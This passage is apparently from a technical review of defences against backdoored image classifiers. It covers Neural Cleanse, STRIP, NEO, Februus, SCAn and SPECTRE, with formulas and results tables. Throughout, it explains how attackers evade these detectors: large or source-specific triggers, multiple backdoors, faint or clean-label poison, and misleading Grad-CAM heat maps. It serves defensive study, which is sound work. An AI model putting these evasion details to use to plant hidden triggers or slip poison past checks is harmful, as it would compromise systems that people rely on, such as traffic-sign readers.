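The pattern was essential for the four models backdoored through poisoned training data. When Wang and colleagues trained them further on clean images alone, the attack still succeeded more than 93% of the time. In the other two models, the attacker had chosen a trigger that strongly activated selected neurons and then retrained the model. Further training on clean images alone reduced the attack's success rate in these two models to 10.9% and 0%.

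This defence needs white-box access and a fair amount of trusted data. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has correctly labelled samples. They used the training set for the search and report similar results with test images. The search formula uses no label except the candidate class, so ground-truth labels matter mainly for the repair. A tenth of the German training set is about 3,500 labelled images, which someone who downloaded a model may not have.

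The search also has to run once for every class. For the face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours when the researchers stopped the full search early and continued with only the most suspicious classes and a random sample. They estimate that a full search of a face recogniser with 2,622 classes could take up to 17 days.

Large triggers are harder to detect because the patterns they produce are no longer unusually small. On German traffic signs, detection failed once the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit depends on how large the patterns for ordinary classes are, and was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for the face recogniser with 1,283 classes. An attacker can also hide a backdoor by adding others, because small patterns became too common to stand out when more than 8 of the 43 sign classes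 had backdoors.

Source-specific triggers are another problem, since no small pattern works on every image. Wang and colleagues suggest searching separately for every pair of source and target classes. This worked for a single pair of digits, but it multiplies the computation by the number of classes. Gao and colleagues also point out in their review that different runs of the search can find different patterns, and that unlearning a pattern that differs from the real trigger may leave much of the backdoor in place.

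### Filtering inputs by the model's predictions

A user who can only query a model cannot search it with gradients or retrain it, but can still test each input. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the incoming image with several clean ones and looks at the model's predictions for the blended images. A clean 8 blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0 produces varied predictions. If the image carries a trigger for the class 7, the trigger usually survives the blending, and the model then confidently predicts 7 for every blend.

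STRIP measures this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several classes. For the blended image *n*, let *y*ᵢ be the probability that the model gives to class *i*. Its entropy is

*H*ₙ = −Σᵢ *y*ᵢ log₂ *y*ᵢ

and the score for the incoming image is the average over all *N* blended images:

*H* = (1/*N*) Σₙ *H*ₙ

With ten classes, the score ranges from 0, when the model gives one class all the probability for each blended image, to about 3.3, when it gives every class equal probability. The formula does not check whether the blended images receive the same class. It works because the model usually spreads probability across several classes for a blend of two clean images, but concentrates it on one class when the blend contains a trigger.

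The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. They score many clean images, fit a normal distribution to the scores, and decide what share of clean images they are willing to reject. For CIFAR-10 with a small trigger, clean images had an average score of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Rejecting 1% of them puts the threshold at 0.28, and STRIP treats any input with a score at or below that as triggered.

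With a 1% rejection rate for clean inputs and 100 blended images per input, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in each test on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. It missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a small square trigger, although Gao and colleagues write that this rate always kept misses below 1%. Rejecting 3% of clean digits reduced the misses to 0.75%.

Large triggers were less of a problem for STRIP than for Neural Cleanse. When Gao and colleagues blended a faint *Hello Kitty* picture over the whole image, STRIP still separated all triggered images from clean ones, but the margin was narrow. Perfect separation required a threshold between 0.0024, the highest score for a triggered image, and 0.0035, the lowest for a clean image.

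The method is also fast. On the traffic signs, ten blended images were enough, and checking them added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6.

STRIP needs only some clean images to blend with and a model that returns probabilities. It does not need ground-truth labels, training or access to the model's internals. If the model returns only a hard label, every *y*ᵢ is 0 or 1 and the score is zero for every input, so it cannot separate backdoored inputs from clean ones. A defender could instead count how often the predicted class changes, but the reported error rates are for the version that uses probabilities.

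STRIP needs only black-box access, but it is still anomaly detection because it rejects inputs whose scores are unusually low compared with those of clean inputs. Black-box access therefore does not distinguish input purification from anomaly detection. Purification differs from STRIP in returning a usable input rather than a warning.

STRIP's main weakness is source-specific triggers, which are designed to work only on images from certain classes. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger worked on 98.2% of images from seven source classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. To create such a backdoor, the attacker also adds triggered images from the other classes to the training data with their correct labels. Blending a triggered cat with a clean ship may then weaken the trigger's effect, because the model has learned to ignore the trigger on ships. The scores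 of triggered and clean images still had different distributions, but a defender with no triggered examples could not set a reliable threshold. Gao and colleagues left such triggers to future work.

They also tried to evade their own method. They blended triggered images with clean ones, gave the results random labels and added them to the training data, which made the model as unsure about blended triggered images as about clean ones. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time, but clean images now scored above 3.0, up from an average of about 1.1, so a defender who checked those scores would notice that something was wrong with the model. Some later backdoors have also avoided detection. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), the entropies of 20 images had very similar distributions with and without the trigger.

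*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses gradients to find the region of an image that most influenced the prediction, pastes it onto 100 clean images, and counts how many the model assigns to the same class as the original image. Since a large region could change predictions by covering the object, it repeats the test with random noise in place of the region. The defender rejects inputs whose results lie too far from those of clean images. SentiNet caught 99.2% of successful attacks on a backdoored face recogniser and wrongly rejected 0.3% of clean images. On one of Gu and colleagues' sign detectors, it caught 85% and wrongly rejected 13%. It takes about 2.5 seconds per image and works only if the trigger is small.

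Gao and colleagues count a method as white-box only if it needs access to the network's inner neurons, so they list SentiNet and Neural Cleanse as black-box. But both methods use gradients, so neither would work for a customer who can only send images to a service.

### Changing the input with only queries

*Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning* (Udeshi, Peng and colleagues, 2019) introduced NEO, which tries to find the trigger and cover it. NEO places a square in the image's dominant colour at up to 400 random positions and checks whether the predicted class changes. A change may mean that the square has covered a trigger or an important part of the object. To tell which, NEO pastes the covered pixels onto clean images of the newly predicted class. If the prediction changes for enough of these images, NEO treats the pixels as a trigger and returns the prediction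 for the covered image. For later images, it checks only the position where it found the trigger.

The only model output NEO needs is the predicted class, so it works even in the hard-label case. It also needs clean images sorted by class, and therefore ground-truth labels. Udeshi and colleagues take these labelled images from the training data that the user gave to the outside company. They assume that the trigger is small, fits inside a square and always appears in roughly the same place.

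In a stream of 500 images, 50 of them with triggers, NEO identified 76% of the triggered traffic signs, 86% of the triggered faces and all of the triggered digits. It wrongly flagged 1.8% of the clean signs and none of the clean faces or digits. In a separate test with triggers on every image, it raised accuracy on stop signs from 5.5% to 74.2% with a yellow square, from 1.8% to 81.0% with a flower and from 2.9% to 76.1% with a bomb. Accuracy on the same signs without triggers was 92.1%. Accuracy on faces rose from 6.4% to 73.6%, close to the 74.9% without triggers.

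Udeshi and colleagues also report that NEO reduced the attack success rate on traffic signs to 7.1%, compared with 28.8% for fine-pruning. The comparison is unfair to fine-pruning because the 28.8% is Liu and colleagues' result for an attack that aimed for any wrong answer, whereas NEO faced an attack with a single target class.

NEO handled source-specific triggers better than STRIP. An early version missed them because it pasted the covered pixels onto images from all classes. A later version used only images from the newly predicted class and detected 100% of triggered digits and 91% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. To detect a trigger, NEO must still find a colour and position that change the prediction, and it was not designed for triggers spread across the image. Gao and colleagues add in their review that the covering square sometimes hides the object's main feature.

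The search can be very slow because NEO searches every image until it finds a trigger. For the 500 traffic signs, the total time was 6,863 seconds when the first triggered image came a tenth of the way through, and 33,060 seconds when it came after four fifths, which average about 14 and 66 seconds per sign. Udeshi and colleagues also report 4.4 milliseconds per image, for digits when a triggered image arrives early in the stream.

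Sarkar, Alkindi and Maniatakos (2020), in *Backdoor Suppression in Neural Networks using Input Fuzzing and Majority Voting*, avoid the search by making several copies of every image, adding different noise to each, and returning the class the model predicts most often. They expect the noise to disrupt a trigger, which has few features, but to leave the object recognisable because it has many. The method never decides whether an input carries a trigger, so it is closer to input purification than NEO is.

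The noise is hard to choose, since too little leaves the trigger working and too much hides the object. Sarkar and colleagues put dummy triggers on images and measured accuracy with different types and amounts of noise. This requires images with ground-truth labels but no knowledge of the attacker's trigger. Accuracy on images with unknown triggers improved by 91.8% on MNIST but by only 50% on CIFAR-10. The method took at most 4.2 milliseconds when the copies ran in parallel and 97.3 milliseconds when they ran one after another. It assumes that the trigger is small, which Gao and colleagues consider unrealistic in their review.

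Neither NEO nor noise would let a car reliably read a stickered stop sign in time. NEO could take many seconds, and noise worked much less well on colour photographs than on digits. STRIP can reject the image faster, but the car still has to decide whether to stop. Wang and colleagues suggest that a filter could give suspicious inputs a "safe" class, but no traffic sign is safe in every situation, and treating an unreadable sign as "stop" could cause a crash on a fast road. Chou and colleagues suggest combining predictions from several video frames, but SentiNet takes 2.5 seconds to check one frame, and a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 35 metres in that time. Doan and colleagues instead tried to remove the trigger and restore the image at run time, so that the model could still classify the sign.

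## 2019 to 2020: DeepCleanse and Februus clean the input instead

In 2019 Doan and colleagues proposed DeepCleanse, a defence that cuts out the part of an image with the most influence on the model's prediction, fills the gap with plausible content, and has the model classify the repaired image. They called it the first black-box method to sanitize and restore triggered inputs without ground-truth labels or anomaly detection. They published the work in 2020 as Februus, named after the Roman god of purification, and dropped the word "black-box" from the abstract.

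The method is for a defender who did not train the model. Doan and colleagues assume that the attacker controlled the whole training run and that the defender has no poisoned examples and knows nothing about the trigger. The defender has the finished model, clean unlabelled images, and a correctly labelled test set for checking the model's accuracy. The trigger is an object that someone could place in a real scene, such as a sticker on a sign or a flag on a T-shirt, and it works on any image.

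Such a trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image. Doan and colleagues reasoned that so much influence must leave traces inside the network, which a defender could use to find the trigger.

### Finding the region that drives the prediction

Februus finds the influential region with *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which was already well known as a way of explaining predictions. It turns a network's gradients into a heat map of the image regions that support a given class.

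A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps. Each cell of a grid holds an activation for one part of the image, so the grids preserve a rough layout of the scene. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose activations respond to meaningful parts of objects but still have positions. It first gives each feature map *A*ᵏ a weight:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂*y* / ∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

Here *y* is the network's score for the class before it converts the scores to probabilities, *i* and *j* give the position of a cell, and *Z* is the number of cells. Each derivative measures how much the score would rise if the activation in that cell rose slightly. The weight is the average over all cells, so it measures how much the feature map as a whole supports the class. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps:

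*L* = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Negative cells probably contain evidence for other classes, and without ReLU the heat maps sometimes covered more than the intended object.

Suppose the model has classified a stickered stop sign as a speed-limit sign. One feature map is active at the sticker and has a weight of 0.5, because stronger activations there would raise the speed-limit score. Another is active along the eight-sided edge and has a weight of −0.2. If the activations are 4 at the sticker and 3 at the edge, the weighted values are 2.0 and −0.6. The ReLU turns the second value into 0, which leaves only the sticker in the heat map. The defender can then purify the image by removing the hot region while keeping the evidence for the true class.

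The heat map is coarse. For VGG, a common image network, it has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well the heat map locates objects by drawing a box around its largest hot region in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The network named the right class for 69.6% of the photographs, but the class and the box were both correct for only 43.5%. Covering a sticker is easier than outlining a whole animal because the covered region can be somewhat too large without much harm.

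Grad-CAM also takes far less computation than older methods that covered one part of the image after another and recorded how the prediction changed. It needs one ordinary pass through the network and a partial backward pass to compute the gradients. The two approaches gave very similar heat maps in Selvaraju and colleagues' examples.

### Removing the region and filling the gap

Februus scales the heat map to values from 0 to 1, then replaces every part of the image whose value exceeds a threshold with a neutral-coloured box. Doan and colleagues call this threshold a sensitivity parameter and choose it separately for each task. A lower threshold is more likely to remove the whole trigger, but it also destroys more of the image.

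The defender has no triggered images, so they can measure how much a given threshold damages clean images but not how much of a trigger it removes. Doan and colleagues therefore use a labelled test set to choose a threshold that lowers accuracy by less than 2%. With STRIP, the defender makes a similar compromise when choosing what share of clean inputs to reject.

A grey box in the middle of a sign hides part of the sign as well as the sticker, and classifying images with the hot region missing reduced the model's accuracy by as much as 10%. Februus therefore uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to fill the box. In a GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator scores how real they look. As the discriminator gets better at telling real images from generated ones, the generator has to produce more convincing images to get a good score.

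The generator learns to restore clean images with a piece missing. The missing pieces have random shapes and positions because the trigger could later appear anywhere. The original pixels provide the correct answer, so the images don't need labels.

Let *x* be the original image and *M* a mask that equals 1 in the missing area and 0 elsewhere. The first part of the generator's loss is the distance between the restored pixels and the original ones:

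*L*_fill = ‖*M* · (*G*(*x*, *M*) − *x*)‖

where *G*(*x*, *M*) is the restored image. Multiplying by the mask means that only the missing area counts. On its own, this loss tends to produce blurry patches, because a blurred average is never very far from any of the things that might have been there.

Februus adds two discriminators to correct this. The global discriminator scores the complete restored image, so it penalises a patch that does not fit its surroundings, such as a blue patch on a red sign. The local discriminator scores only the restored area and penalises a patch that lacks realistic detail. Most such networks have only a global discriminator. Doan and colleagues added the local one because the restored area is where the trigger may have been, and the classifier needs a faithful reconstruction there. The generator minimises

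*L*_fill + γ(*L*_global + *L*_local)

where *L*_global and *L*_local fall as the two discriminators' scores for the restored image rise, and γ sets how much realism matters compared with matching the original pixels. Training alternates between the two sides, with several updates of the discriminators for each update of the generator.

At run time, the system cleans every image without deciding whether it carries a trigger. It uses Grad-CAM to find the region that most influences the model's prediction, removes that region, and fills the gap with the generator. The same model, with its weights unchanged, then classifies the repaired image.

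### Results on four datasets

The 2019 version reported results for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Doan and colleagues later added BTSR, which has 62 classes of Belgian traffic signs, and photographs of 170 people from the face dataset VGGFace2. They planted the backdoors as Gu and colleagues had, with triggers on 10% of the training images. The triggers were a flower on the CIFAR-10 images and Belgian signs, a Post-it note on the German signs, and flag stickers or a star-shaped tattoo on the people.

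Before the defence, every backdoored model assigned 100% of triggered images to the target class. The table gives the results with Februus. The GTSRB row comes from the published paper and the other rows from a preprint of it.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on triggered inputs after | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.53% | 90.18% | 90.08% | 0.25% |
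| GTSRB | 96.78% | 95.13% | 96.64% | 0.00% |
| BTSR | 97.04% | 95.60% | 96.98% | 0.12% |
| VGGFace2 | 91.86% | 91.74% | 91.76% | 0.00% |

The attack success rate fell almost to zero. The models also classified triggered images nearly as accurately as they had classified clean ones before the defence, which is much better than only stopping the attack.

The abstract's claim of "no loss of performance for sanitized inputs, Trojaned or benign" is nevertheless overstated. Clean accuracy on the German signs fell by 1.65 percentage points. This increased the error rate by about half, from 3.22% to 4.87%, which is about 210 additional mistakes on the 12,630 test images. Accuracy fell by 1.44 points on the Belgian signs and by much less on CIFAR-10 and the faces.

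On both sets of signs, Februus worked better on triggered images than on clean ones, probably because of what the heat map marks in each. In a triggered image, it marks the evidence for the attacker's class, which is mostly the sticker, so removing the marked area leaves the sign largely intact. In a clean image, the predicted class is usually the true one, so the heat map marks the features that identify the sign. Februus then removes those features and has to reconstruct them.

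Speed is one of Februus's main strengths. On a consumer graphics card, the whole process added 6 to 8 milliseconds per image for CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, and 29.9 milliseconds for the faces, which use a larger network. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 11 centimetres in 8 milliseconds. Doan and colleagues write that SentiNet, which also uses Grad-CAM, takes 23.3 seconds for the same face task. That time is about nine times the figure SentiNet's developers gave, but Februus would be far faster by either measure.

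### Harder triggers

Februus worked well against several triggers at once. When Doan and colleagues used different face triggers for the same target class, the attack success rate after purification was 0.01%. When each trigger had its own target class, the average rate was 0.04%. Unlike NEO, Februus does not assume anything about where the trigger is.

Large triggers are harder to clean up because they hide more of the object. On the German signs, a trigger covering a quarter of the image had an attack success rate of only 1.93% after purification, but accuracy on triggered signs fell to 80.61%. The remaining 17% or so were misclassified as something other than the attacker's target. Once the trigger covers the symbol on a sign, the generator can paint a plausible sign but can't determine which one was there. Doan and colleagues point out that people would easily notice a trigger of this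 size.

Februus presents this as an advantage over Neural Cleanse, whose limit it gives as 6.25% of the image. Neural Cleanse reported a limit of 19% for German traffic signs, so the advantage is smaller than it appears. It is still real, because Neural Cleanse fails to detect the backdoor above its limit, whereas Februus still blocks most attacks but loses accuracy.

The weakest result was for source-specific triggers. Doan and colleagues trained a face recogniser whose trigger was meant to work on only 50 of the 170 people. The trigger worked on 97.95% of those 50 people's images, but it also worked on other people, with success rates of up to 17.7%. Februus reduced the attack success rate for the 50 people to 15.24%, and accuracy on triggered images was 83.61%.

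Here the model's output depends on the person as well as the trigger. The heat map may therefore spread over both and leave part of the trigger below the threshold, although Doan and colleagues do not test this explanation. They note that the defender could lower the attack success rate by accepting a greater loss of accuracy. Even so, Februus has an advantage over STRIP against these triggers because it does not blend the image with others.

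Februus assumes that the trigger does not cover the whole image. According to *HaS-Nets* (2020), which proposes a defence for people who collect training data from many sources, a trigger spread over the entire image produces a heat map that is just as spread out, so Februus has to remove too much for the generator to reconstruct the original. *HaS-Nets* also lists the difficulty of training GANs as a limitation, but adds that no published attack had yet defeated Februus.

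Doan and colleagues found that an attacker could mislead Grad-CAM by adding noise to the whole image. The noise moved the hot region to a place the attacker chose, which would leave the trigger untouched. They consider this attack impractical because a sticker cannot alter the rest of the scene and the noise might also stop the trigger from working. They also cite SentiNet, which found that changes confined to the trigger did not mislead Grad-CAM in this way. Their argument is reasonable for a camera on a road but weaker for a service that accepts uploaded files, because the sender controls every pixel.

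### Tests by other researchers

Independent tests gave less favourable results. In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared Februus with their own purification method. They used the image generators that Doan and colleagues had released, but replaced Grad-CAM with two newer variants, XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, because their classifiers were more complex. Their visible triggers were coloured patches, small pictures and random curves.

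On CIFAR-10, their results for these triggers were close to the original ones. Accuracy on triggered images was 87.0% with XGrad-CAM and 91.0% with Grad-CAM++, compared with 93.3% for clean images without a defence. The other tests, shown in the table, gave worse results.

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success before | XGrad-CAM: accuracy on triggered inputs / attack success | Grad-CAM++: accuracy on triggered inputs / attack success |
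|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, visible patches and curves | 98.6% | 50.9% / 38.0% | 73.9% / 14.6% |
| CIFAR-10, different curves on each image | 98.4% | 29.9% / 68.1% | 55.8% / 35.9% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label attack with a pattern in each corner | 99.5% | 63.7% / 33.9% | 85.7% / 10.4% |
| Faces, faint noise in one corner | 98.1% | 74.6% / 21.4% | 72.5% / 23.6% |

The sample-specific curves caused the most trouble because they often consist of several separate fragments, and a heat map that finds one may miss the others. The pattern in all four corners raises a similar problem, since a model may still recognise the trigger if one or two corners remain.

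Sun and colleagues also found that accuracy on clean VGGFace2 faces fell from 95.5% to 65.5% with XGrad-CAM and to 63.1% with Grad-CAM++. Doan and colleagues had reported a loss of about 0.1 points on the same dataset. Telling people apart depends on fine details, and a generator may paint a realistic nose that doesn't match the person's own. Februus would replace more of these details with a lower threshold or a broader heat map.

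These results show that the method depends heavily on its settings, but they do not directly contradict the original ones, because the classifiers, triggers and heat maps were different. Changing only the heat map lowered the attack success rate on German signs from 38.0% to 14.6%. Sun and colleagues conclude that Februus is sensitive to both the heat map and the threshold, and that choosing the threshold requires a held-out test set. They could not run it on ImageNet because no trained generator was available for those images. A defender with a new kind of image would have to train one.

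### Does Februus need only black-box access?

The method is not black-box under the usual definition, although the 2019 paper claimed it was. Grad-CAM needs the activations of the last convolutional layer and the gradients of the class score with respect to them. A customer who can only send images to an online service gets neither. Sun and colleagues therefore class Februus as white-box, and they developed their own method for defenders who see only the predicted class.

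Doan and colleagues may have used "black-box" more loosely. DeepCleanse needs no prior knowledge of how the attacker poisoned the network or what the trigger looks like, and it can be attached to a model without retraining it. The field also used the term inconsistently. A 2020 review, which Doan co-wrote, listed SentiNet as black-box, although SentiNet relies on the same heat maps.

The published abstract describes Februus more narrowly, as the first defence that can sanitize triggered inputs at run time without anomaly detection, retraining or costly labelled data. This description is more accurate. The change excludes only the customers of an online service that runs a model bought from a supplier, and makes no difference to the service itself or to someone who downloads a model.

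In principle, a customer could replace Grad-CAM with the older technique of covering parts of the image and watching how the prediction changes. That would require many queries per image, and NEO's similar search took up to about a minute per traffic sign.

### Does it need no labelled data?

The claim about labels is true of the generator. It learns from clean images with random pieces missing, so Doan and colleagues can train it on large numbers of cheap, unlabelled images. Those images must still be free of triggers, because a generator trained on signs with stickers might learn to paint the stickers back. This requirement is modest if the defender collects the images independently of the attacker.

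Doan and colleagues' method of choosing the threshold does need ground-truth labels, because it measures how far accuracy falls on a test set. A company buying a traffic-sign detector could realistically have a labelled test set, which is much smaller than the data needed to train the model. But a defender with no labelled images could not set the threshold this way, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a poor choice can do serious harm.

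A defender may be able to set the threshold without labels. A backdoored model classifies most clean images correctly, so the defender could run unlabelled clean images through the model with and without purification and count how often the predicted class changes. A threshold that rarely changes the prediction would rarely reduce accuracy. The whole method would then be label-free, but the published results use thresholds set with labels.

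The paper's comparison with other defences is also less clear-cut than it appears. Its table lists "yes" for STRIP under "costly labeled data", although STRIP does not use ground-truth labels. It lists "no" for DeepInspect, a 2019 method that searches for triggers without clean data and then repairs the model. Februus was therefore not alone in being label-free, but it was unusual in both training its generator without labels and returning a usable answer while the model was running.

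### Does it avoid anomaly detection?

Februus removes a region from almost every image, clean or triggered. It scales each heat map to run from 0 to 1, so the hottest part of almost any image has a value of 1 and lies above the threshold. The threshold determines how much of the image to remove. Februus never rejects an image or compares its score with the scores of clean ones, so it does not perform anomaly detection in the usual sense.

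Februus does, however, look for something unusual within each image. It works because the trigger influences the prediction far more than the surrounding pixels do, and Doan and colleagues write that this bias allows them to "detect the Trojan". Activation clustering makes a comparable assumption about separability, but between whole examples. An attacker can weaken either defence by making the trigger less conspicuous to the network. If a trigger's influence is spread over the whole image, Februus has no compact region to cut out.

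Februus alters every clean image because it does not decide which inputs to accept or reject, and this causes the additional errors on German signs. A filter such as STRIP leaves the clean images it accepts unchanged, so its only mistakes on clean images are rejections.

Activation clustering does not appear in the paper's comparison table. Doan and colleagues set it aside because an attacker is unlikely to supply triggered examples along with the model. That objection does not apply to a company that trains its own model on unchecked data. In the column on costly labelled data, the entry for activation clustering would have been "no", the same as for Februus.

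## From 2020: poisoned data that does not form its own cluster

Activation clustering relies on the separability assumption that poisoned and clean examples of a class have clearly different activations. The 2018 tests favoured this assumption because the triggers were easy to see, the poisoned examples had false labels, and poison made up about a tenth or more of the target class. When later researchers changed these conditions, detection often failed. Attackers who know about the defence can also design poisoned examples to violate the assumption.

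Researchers proposed several repairs, but some of them need a trusted clean set, which activation clustering had avoided.

### Letting the data choose the number of groups

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, report that in many cases splitting a class in two with k-means does not separate poisoned images from clean ones. They describe a defence known as cluster impurity, which replaces k-means with a Gaussian mixture model. The model treats a class's activations as several overlapping clouds of points, each with its own centre and shape. It chooses the number of clouds with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

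BIC = *p* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *p* is the number of values the model has to fit, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* measures how well the model fits them. The defender picks the model with the lowest BIC, so an extra cloud must improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for its additional values.

The defender then blurs the images in each group and classifies them again with the same network. Blurring tends to destroy a faint or tiny trigger, so if many images in a group change class, the group is probably poison. This test needs no trusted data, but its threshold depends on the kind of images. It should also work less well on clean-label poison, because those images still show the target class without the trigger.

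Xiang and colleagues found that BIC always chose a single cluster when each example had too many activations, even for the poisoned class. This is because BIC penalises each added parameter. A cluster with a full covariance matrix, which describes how every pair of activations varies together, adds 66 parameters in 10 dimensions but 131,841 in 512. For BIC to choose two clusters in a class of 5,000 images, the second must therefore raise 2 ln *L* by about 0.1 per image in 10 dimensions and about 225 per image in 512.

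Their own method does not use clustering. For each pair of classes, it searches for a faint pattern that, when added to images of the first class, makes the network assign most of them to the second. Subtracting the same pattern from images labelled as the second class should change as many predictions as possible. If a poisoned stop sign is labelled as a speed-limit sign, subtracting the trigger should turn the prediction back to "stop", while subtracting a faint pattern from a genuine speed-limit sign should make no difference. An abnormally small pattern indicates an attack, and the defender deletes the images whose predictions change.

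On CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack success rate to at most 4.9% after retraining, again without trusted data. The method covers only faint patterns added to an image. It also needs a separate search for every ordered pair of classes, or 90 searches for CIFAR-10 and 1,806 for the 43 German traffic signs.

### Triggers that work on only some classes

Ordinary triggers are easy to separate because they dominate the network's activations. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed this on German traffic signs in *Demon in the Variant*. They added 200 triggered images from one class, about 0.5% of the training data. The trigger then worked on 54.6% of images across all classes, and on 98.7% of random images without a traffic sign. The network had learned to recognise the trigger almost independently of the sign.

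A source-specific trigger works only if the network recognises the image's original class as well as the trigger, so the activations depend much more on the ordinary content of the image. When Tang and colleagues plotted the activations along their two main directions of variation, images with an ordinary trigger lay apart from the clean images of the target class, while those with a source-specific trigger were mixed in with the clean ones.

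They measured the effect on 1,376 traffic-sign models and 320 CIFAR-10 models for each kind of trigger. The table shows the share of clean classes that each defence wrongly flagged when it was set to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. They proposed SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer) as a fix.

| Defence | Signs, ordinary trigger | Signs, source-specific | CIFAR-10, ordinary trigger | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
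|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

At a false-alarm rate of 77.5%, the method flags about 33 of the 42 clean sign classes, which makes it useless for finding the poisoned one. Filters that check one input at a time did no better. On the signs, STRIP's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% to 75.4%, and SentiNet's from 0.1% to 82.6%.

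Activation clustering examines each class on its own, whereas SCAn uses what the classes have in common. It writes the activations *r* of an image from class *t* as

*r* = μₜ + ε

The vector μₜ is the same for every image in the class. The vector ε captures variation such as lighting and angle, and SCAn assumes that its distribution is the same in every class. This is plausible for traffic signs because stop signs and speed-limit signs appear in similar light and from similar angles. A clean class then has one centre, μₜ, while a poisoned class has two, one for its clean images and one for the poisoned ones.

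SCAn first uses clean images to estimate *S*, the covariance matrix of ε, which describes how much activations ordinarily vary in each direction. It then divides each class of the suspect training set into two groups at random, estimates their centres, and reassigns each image to the group that fits it better, taking *S* into account. It repeats this until the groups stop changing. Finally, it tests whether two centres fit the class much better than one:

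*J* = Σ [(*r* − μ)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*r* − μ) − (*r* − μⱼ)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*r* − μⱼ)]

The sum runs over all images in the class, μ is the centre of the whole class, and μⱼ is the centre of the image's own group. SCAn compares *J* across classes using the median absolute deviation, as Neural Cleanse does with pattern sizes, and flags any class whose resulting score exceeds about 7.4.

Multiplying by *S*⁻¹ measures distances relative to ordinary variation. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 in a direction related to brightness and 1 in another direction, and the poison lies 4 units from the clean images in the second direction. K-means weights both directions equally, so it will probably split the class into bright and dark images. Relative to ordinary variation, the poison is four standard deviations from the clean images.

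SCAn therefore needs a trusted set of clean images, although a small one can be enough. It still found the poisoned class when the clean images made up only 0.3% of the dataset, and when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were contaminated.

SCAn has more trouble when an attacker poisons many classes, because its comparison relies on most classes being clean. With a clean set equal to 1% of the training data, it began to miss poisoned classes when there were eight or more triggers, each with its own target class. Gao and colleagues note the same weakness in their review. A larger clean set helps, but Tang and colleagues needed 18% of the dataset to handle attacks on 21 of the 43 sign classes.

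They also searched automatically for a trigger that would defeat SCAn by lowering its score. The search ran for a month on two graphics processors without success. This is encouraging, but they tested only one search method, and the attacker had no access to the model's internals.

### Few poisoned images, faint triggers and correct labels

If an attacker adds 125 poisoned images to one class of CIFAR-10, they make up 0.25% of the dataset but 2.4% of that class. Such small amounts can be enough for an attack. In Le and colleagues' tests on models for computer code, every attack had a 100% success rate, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

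In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested how well defences find small amounts of poison. They added images of trucks with a trigger, labelled "deer", to CIFAR-10, then cleaned the dataset with each defence and trained a new model on the result. The table gives the attack's success rate on each new model.

| Trigger and number of poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
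|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel, 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel, 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Three different pixels, 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Faint wave pattern, 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| Faint wave pattern, 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

When 125 images were poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, both older defences made the attack stronger. Hayase and colleagues explain that spectral signatures removed clean images and left the poisoned ones, so the retrained model learned from a higher proportion of poisoned images.

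The clustering column understates how much poison activation clustering can remove. Hayase and colleagues specified which of the two groups to clean, but the method then removed only a limited number of images from that group, at random. Deleting the whole group would have removed more poison, but also more clean images.

Tran and colleagues had found spectral signatures least effective against weak attacks, but the faint wave pattern shows that strong attacks can also escape detection. Spectral signatures compare images along the direction of greatest variation. Clean images of deer may vary most in a direction unrelated to how the poison differs from them, such as brightness in the example above, and the method can then miss the poison.

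Clean-label attacks caused similar problems. In 2020, Gao and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether inspecting training data would work against them, because inspection methods assume that the poison comes from another class. Hayase and colleagues later counted how many clean-label images each defence removed. In one test with 250 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed 47, clustering 78 and SPECTRE all 250. In another with 125, they removed 0, 24 and 125. In some tests, however, spectral signatures found all 250 poisoned images despite their correct labels.

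SPECTRE deals with the problem of direction in four steps:

1. Reduce the 4,096 activations of each image in a class to the *k* directions of greatest variation. A class has only about 5,000 images, too few to estimate a covariance matrix for all the activations.
2. Estimate the average μ̂ and covariance matrix Σ̂ of the clean images with a robust method, one that remains accurate when a small share of the data is bad.
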